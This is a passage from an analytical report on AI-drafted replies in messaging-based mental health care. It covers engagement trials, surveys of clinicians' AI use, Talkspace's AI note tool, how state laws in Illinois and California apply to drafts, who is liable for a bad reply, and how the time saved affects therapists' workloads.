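Suggested replies could also help indirectly, by keeping clients involved for longer, but two trials of AI without a clinician suggest that this may not be enough. Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to a six-week self-guided course for depression with automated feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. In the feedback version, an animated character responded to what people wrote with sympathy and advice, while in the other version it said things like "Uh-huh".

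People who got real feedback were more likely to take part each week (odds ratio 1.23), but average depression scores did not differ significantly between the groups, either after the course or three months later. Among people who completed at least three sessions, those who got the feedback looked somewhat better at follow-up. But feedback affected who kept going, so the people who reached three sessions may have differed between the groups.

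Sympathy seemed to matter more than advice for keeping people involved. Those who received a sympathetic response in the first week had about ten times the odds of completing an exercise in every later week. Much of this gap probably arose because people had to write something to receive a response, and those who start a course promptly are more likely to continue anyway.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, people similarly used a newer kind of tool more than digital workbooks over six weeks, but their clinical outcomes were no better. Clients may respond differently to a clinician's messages, since they can feel that they owe a person a reply. Even so, services should not assume that clients who write more often are getting better.

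#### The value of a faster reply

None of these trials tested whether faster replies help clients. Both versions of the Japanese course responded immediately, and the Swedish clients received AI and human feedback on the same weekly schedule. To test speed, researchers would have to give clients equally good replies after different delays, which the trial comparing messaging therapy with weekly video sessions did not do either.

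How much a fast reply helps probably depends on what the client is waiting for. If the woman who shouted at her mother writes on Sunday night, a reply on Monday morning may help her get through the next night, while one on Wednesday may arrive after the worst has passed. If she has sent a completed worksheet, a day's delay is unlikely to matter. Quick replies could even do some harm if she starts turning to her therapist for reassurance before trying anything herself, a particular risk in treating anxiety.

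The case for speed is stronger in live chat, because a client who gets no answer can leave. On the Indian helpline, slow replies were a possible trigger for suspecting AI, but a less common one than replies that missed the point. Sending a generic draft 20 seconds sooner may therefore make a client trust the counsellor less. For a client in immediate danger, a few minutes could matter more than any improvement in wording. But most of that delay may come before a counsellor opens the chat, and faster drafts can shorten that wait only by freeing someone to answer.

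## What decides whether a service adopts suggested replies?

A clinician chooses what to do with a suggested reply, but her employer buys the software, sets her caseload and decides what to tell clients. A service might reject a tool its clinicians would like, or keep paying for one they rarely open.

### More notes than replies

Mental health professionals have taken up AI quickly, though mostly for tasks other than replying to clients. In an American Psychological Association survey reported by the public broadcaster KPBS (2025), 56% of psychologists used AI tools in their practice, up from 29% a year earlier. Nearly a third used them monthly, so many of the 56% must use them only occasionally. In Sweden, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) surveyed 1,077 people for *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*. About 30% used generative AI at work daily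 or weekly, and more than a third had never done so. The most common use was looking up and checking information.

In surveys that ask about particular tasks, more clinicians report using AI for notes than for correspondence. In the American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 members, 20% used AI for clinical notes and 12% for administration. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), a survey of 528 people, most of them licensed psychologists, about 18% had used AI to write session notes and 14% to write emails. Some of those emails probably went to colleagues or insurers, or only rescheduled appointments, so fewer than 14% are likely to have used AI to answer a client in distress.

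The clearest figure on the use of AI-drafted replies comes from general medicine. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 19% of physicians used AI drafts for portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. About 30% used AI for progress notes and similar documents.

Clinicians don't seem to have to trust AI before a service can get them to use it. Only 20% of the National Register's respondents agreed, even somewhat, that they trust AI, but 57% had used it for work in the previous six months. So at least a third of respondents used it without agreeing that they trust it. Almost all users (97%) reported reviewing or editing what it wrote, which may be why they were willing to use it.

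### Resistance, or reasonable doubt?

In *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*, Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues asked 61 American mental health professionals what would hold back AI in clinical care over the next two years. Forty-six (75.4%) chose clinicians' behaviour or resistance to change, and 41 (67.2%) chose unclear evidence that the tools work. Fewer chose technical integration (26), cost (25) or a lack of support from administrators (16).

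Even in a random sample of this size, the true share naming resistance could be from 63% to 84%. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited participants on LinkedIn and through mailing lists linked to OPTT, a digital mental health company that two of the researchers co-founded. No psychiatrists took part. The paper appeared in September 2026, but participants gave their answers in autumn 2024.

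At least 26 people must have chosen both of the most common answers, resistance (46 people) and unclear evidence (41). Some therapists whom managers call resistant may only be waiting for evidence that the tool is safe. A good trial might persuade them, but training would do little.

Seventeen respondents thought client messaging was a promising use of AI, 26 did not and 18 answered "maybe". For documentation, the figures were 23, 24 and 14. The difference is too small to mean much in such a small survey, but it is in the same direction as the figures on use.

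### How Talkspace introduced AI notes

The messaging therapy platform Talkspace provides a detailed example of adoption, though of a tool that drafts clinical notes rather than replies. The tool, Smart Notes, launched in April 2024 and writes a draft after each session. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that 1,528 therapists submitted more than 286,000 of these notes in the first year. After the full launch, 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of contractors used the tool in an average week. The contractors averaged only about four hours' work a week, so some may have had few notes to write.

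The company had a committee review the design and a pilot group try the tool first, and it offered therapists live training. Therapist and client both had to consent before the software summarised their sessions. Therapists could decide after each session whether to request a draft.

They also had to make at least one edit before submitting a note, which the software checked. On average, the submitted notes were still 93% similar to the drafts. The same rule would be a poor safeguard for suggested replies, because a therapist can satisfy it by changing one word, and when a draft is already right, she has to alter it for no reason.

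Therapists can also delegate notes to AI more easily than replies, because clients don't normally wait for a note or draw comfort from its wording, and few therapists would object that a progress note is "not my sentences". The high uptake of Smart Notes therefore shows that therapists on a messaging platform will use AI for paperwork, but not that they would let it draft their messages to clients.

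Padmanabhan's paper does not cover suggested replies, but a service that offers them could usefully publish the same kind of figures: how many clinicians use the drafts each week, what share of replies start from a draft, and how much of the draft wording clinicians keep.

### What the law means for an unedited draft

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025 and lets licensed therapists use AI only for administrative support or "supplementary support", such as keeping records. A draft that reschedules an appointment counts as administrative. But supplementary support can't involve "therapeutic communication", which includes writing to someone in distress to offer "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". A draft reply to the woman who shouted at her mother is therapeutic communication, so on a strict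 reading, an Illinois therapist may not use it, however carefully she reads or edits it.

The Act can also be read more leniently. It separately forbids therapists to let AI "directly interact" with clients in therapeutic communication, or produce treatment recommendations without the therapist's review. These limits would be largely unnecessary if every therapeutic use were already illegal, and a suggested reply reaches the client only through the therapist.

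The strict reading fits the wording better, because the Act allows AI "only to the extent" that its use falls within the permitted categories. It also fits the summary by the bill's sponsor, *Illinois Becomes First State to Ban AI Therapists* (Bob Morgan for Illinois), in which therapists may not use AI to engage in therapeutic communication. The state regulator's summary, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), emphasizes therapeutic decisions, which leaves more room for drafts.

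A therapist who sends drafts unchanged has the weakest case under either reading of the law, because she would struggle to show that AI had only assisted her. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. If each message counted as a violation, sending a hundred drafts could in theory lead to $1 million in penalties, so a cautious service would turn off therapeutic drafts.

The Act also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and makes no exception for results that a therapist reviews. This could rule out the Washington platform, which estimates how the client feels in order to rank its replies. It might also rule out software that flags messages hinting at suicide.

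Clients must give written consent if AI supports a session that is recorded or transcribed. It is unclear whether this covers messaging therapy, where the conversation is itself a written record. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes a broader duty that covers all supplementary support. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, so asking each client separately is safest.

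These limits do not apply to everyone who answers clients. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, including psychiatrists, and it exempts peer support. A psychiatrist or peer supporter may therefore be free to send a draft that a psychologist cannot legally send.

#### California

Under California's AB 3030 (California Legislature, 2024), if a provider uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. *California AB 3030* (Wrigley, 2024) lists the providers covered as health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. Whether the law covers a therapist on a messaging platform may therefore depend on how the platform is organised.

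While the bill was under discussion, the legislature amended it to exempt messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed from the disclaimer (Medical Board of California, 2024). A therapist who reads a draft and sends it unchanged does not have to tell the client about the AI, but she must include the disclaimer if she sends the draft unread. Review by an unlicensed volunteer would not be enough for the exemption, though many helplines may fall outside the law.

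A draft the therapist has read and one she hasn't would look identical to the client. The law firm Sheppard Mullin advises providers to make sure that review does not become a "rubber stamp". A service could use the time between opening a draft and sending it to help check this. A therapist who sends a 160-word draft after three seconds has not read it, but one who sends it after a minute may have read it or been doing something else.

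#### Laws passed in 2026

Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. Therapists in Rhode Island therefore probably face the same uncertainty about drafts as those in Illinois. Tennessee's law, in force since July, only stops companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, so it should not affect a draft that a therapist sends. Nevada's 2025 law appears stricter because it bars clinicians from using AI in direct care.

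California state senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 903, which would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Padilla wanted AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

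Lists of states that "ban AI therapy" are a poor guide for a service that wants to offer AI-drafted replies, mainly because a ban on chatbots that replace a therapist does not necessarily cover a draft that a therapist reviews. The lists also differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado and Maine, which are not among Moen's six. Moen includes Utah, which allows mental health chatbots but regulates them.

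Talkspace matches each client with a therapist licensed in the client's state. A national platform like this might have to offer therapeutic drafts in some states and only scheduling drafts in others. That would make the software harder to run, and a therapist licensed in two states would have to remember which clients she can use therapeutic drafts for.

### Who answers for a bad reply?

Suppose a therapist sends the draft about respite care and misses the client's hint that everyone would manage better if the client were gone. The therapist is the obvious person to blame because she could have rejected the draft. Under Illinois law, the therapist keeps "full responsibility" for permitted uses, though the state can also fine a company that breaks the Act. In California, the medical boards can discipline physicians who violate AB 3030.

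These rules concern breaches of the two laws. A reply that complied with both could still harm a client, who would then probably have to complain to a licensing board or sue for negligence. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey made clear rules on liability for errors one of their top priorities for regulation, and some of Stephenson and colleagues' respondents asked who would be accountable for harm.

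Holding the therapist responsible is reasonable if she had time to check the draft, but much less so if her employer gave her forty messages to answer in an hour, or knew that the software often missed hints of suicide and didn't tell her. A service could settle part of this in advance by accepting responsibility for the tool's known faults and for the workload, and by keeping each draft with the message sent. That record would protect a therapist who had corrected a bad draft, but it could be used against one who hadn't.

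Volunteers have no professional licence at stake. If a helpline gives them drafts, it has to supply more of the checking itself.

### Where the saved time goes

Suppose a therapist writes 60 replies a week at ten minutes each, and suggested drafts cut this to eight minutes. That frees two hours a week, but who benefits depends on how she is paid and on her caseload.

| Arrangement | Replies per week | Hours per week | Who benefits |
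|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, same caseload | 60 | 8 | The therapist, or her clients if she spends the time on them |
| Fee per reply, same caseload | 60 | 8 | The therapist, who earns the same in less time |
| Hourly pay, same caseload | 60 | 8 | The service, which pays for two fewer hours |
| Salary, caseload raised by a quarter | 75 | 10 | People who would otherwise have waited |

A therapist on hourly pay has little reason to welcome the tool unless she can fill the two hours it frees with other clients. A fee per reply gives her a strong incentive to use it, but also to check the suggestions less. On a salary with a larger caseload, she works the same ten hours but has more clients' problems to keep in mind, so the job may become harder even though each reply is easier.

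The last arrangement is risky if the service raises the caseload before it knows how much time the drafts save. If they save none, 75 careful replies take twelve and a half hours. To finish in ten, the therapist has to spend two minutes less on each reply, and the easiest way is to check the draft less carefully. The service's records would then show the predicted saving, and managers might conclude that the tool works. One of Stephenson and colleagues' respondents feared that companies would use AI "for efficiency at the cost of quality care", which could happen this way without anyone intending it.

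Talkspace's figures are consistent with therapists using saved time to see more clients. After Smart Notes arrived, full-time therapists' weekly sessions rose from 15.5 to 16.5 and their clients from 18.0 to 19.4, while their recorded hours hardly changed. But Padmanabhan reports that the company's analysis of earlier years supports other explanations, such as natural growth in caseloads. The recorded hours also leave out time spent on notes, which the tool was meant to save, so a therapist who moved an hour from notes to clients would appear to be working longer.

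Talkspace's researchers estimated the time therapists spent on messages by assuming a typing speed of 40 words a minute. A 160-word suggested reply would count as four minutes' work under this method, even if the therapist sent it after a few seconds. A service that set pay or targets this way would reward therapists for using long drafts and approving them quickly.

### Optional or standard?

The best argument for leaving the choice to clinicians is that they differ in what helps them, as the Indian helpline's counsellors did. For someone who prefers to write alone, compulsory drafts would add reading time and might bring no benefit. It is also hard to hold a therapist responsible for a draft she had to use. Voluntary use gives the service useful information, because if clinicians stop opening the tool, something is probably wrong with it. Finally, 85% of the physicians surveyed by the American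 Medical Association wanted to be consulted about AI in their practice or be responsible for adopting it.

If use is voluntary, a client's care may depend on whether her therapist likes software. If the drafts improve replies, some clients will miss that benefit. Standard use would also make it easier to train staff, to tell clients accurately what happens to their messages and to compare results, because the keenest clinicians would no longer be the only users.

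These arguments support giving all clinicians the tool more than they support requiring clinicians to use its text. A mental health service could give all clinicians the same training and, where the law allows, the same risk flags, but let them start with a blank reply, as the hospital pilots did. Requiring them to start from a draft seems premature, because little is known about whether drafts help clients.

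An optional tool can become compulsory in practice. If the service expects 75 replies a week because drafts are available, a therapist who prefers to write her own replies and completes 60 will miss her target. Use is voluntary only if she can meet the target without the tool.
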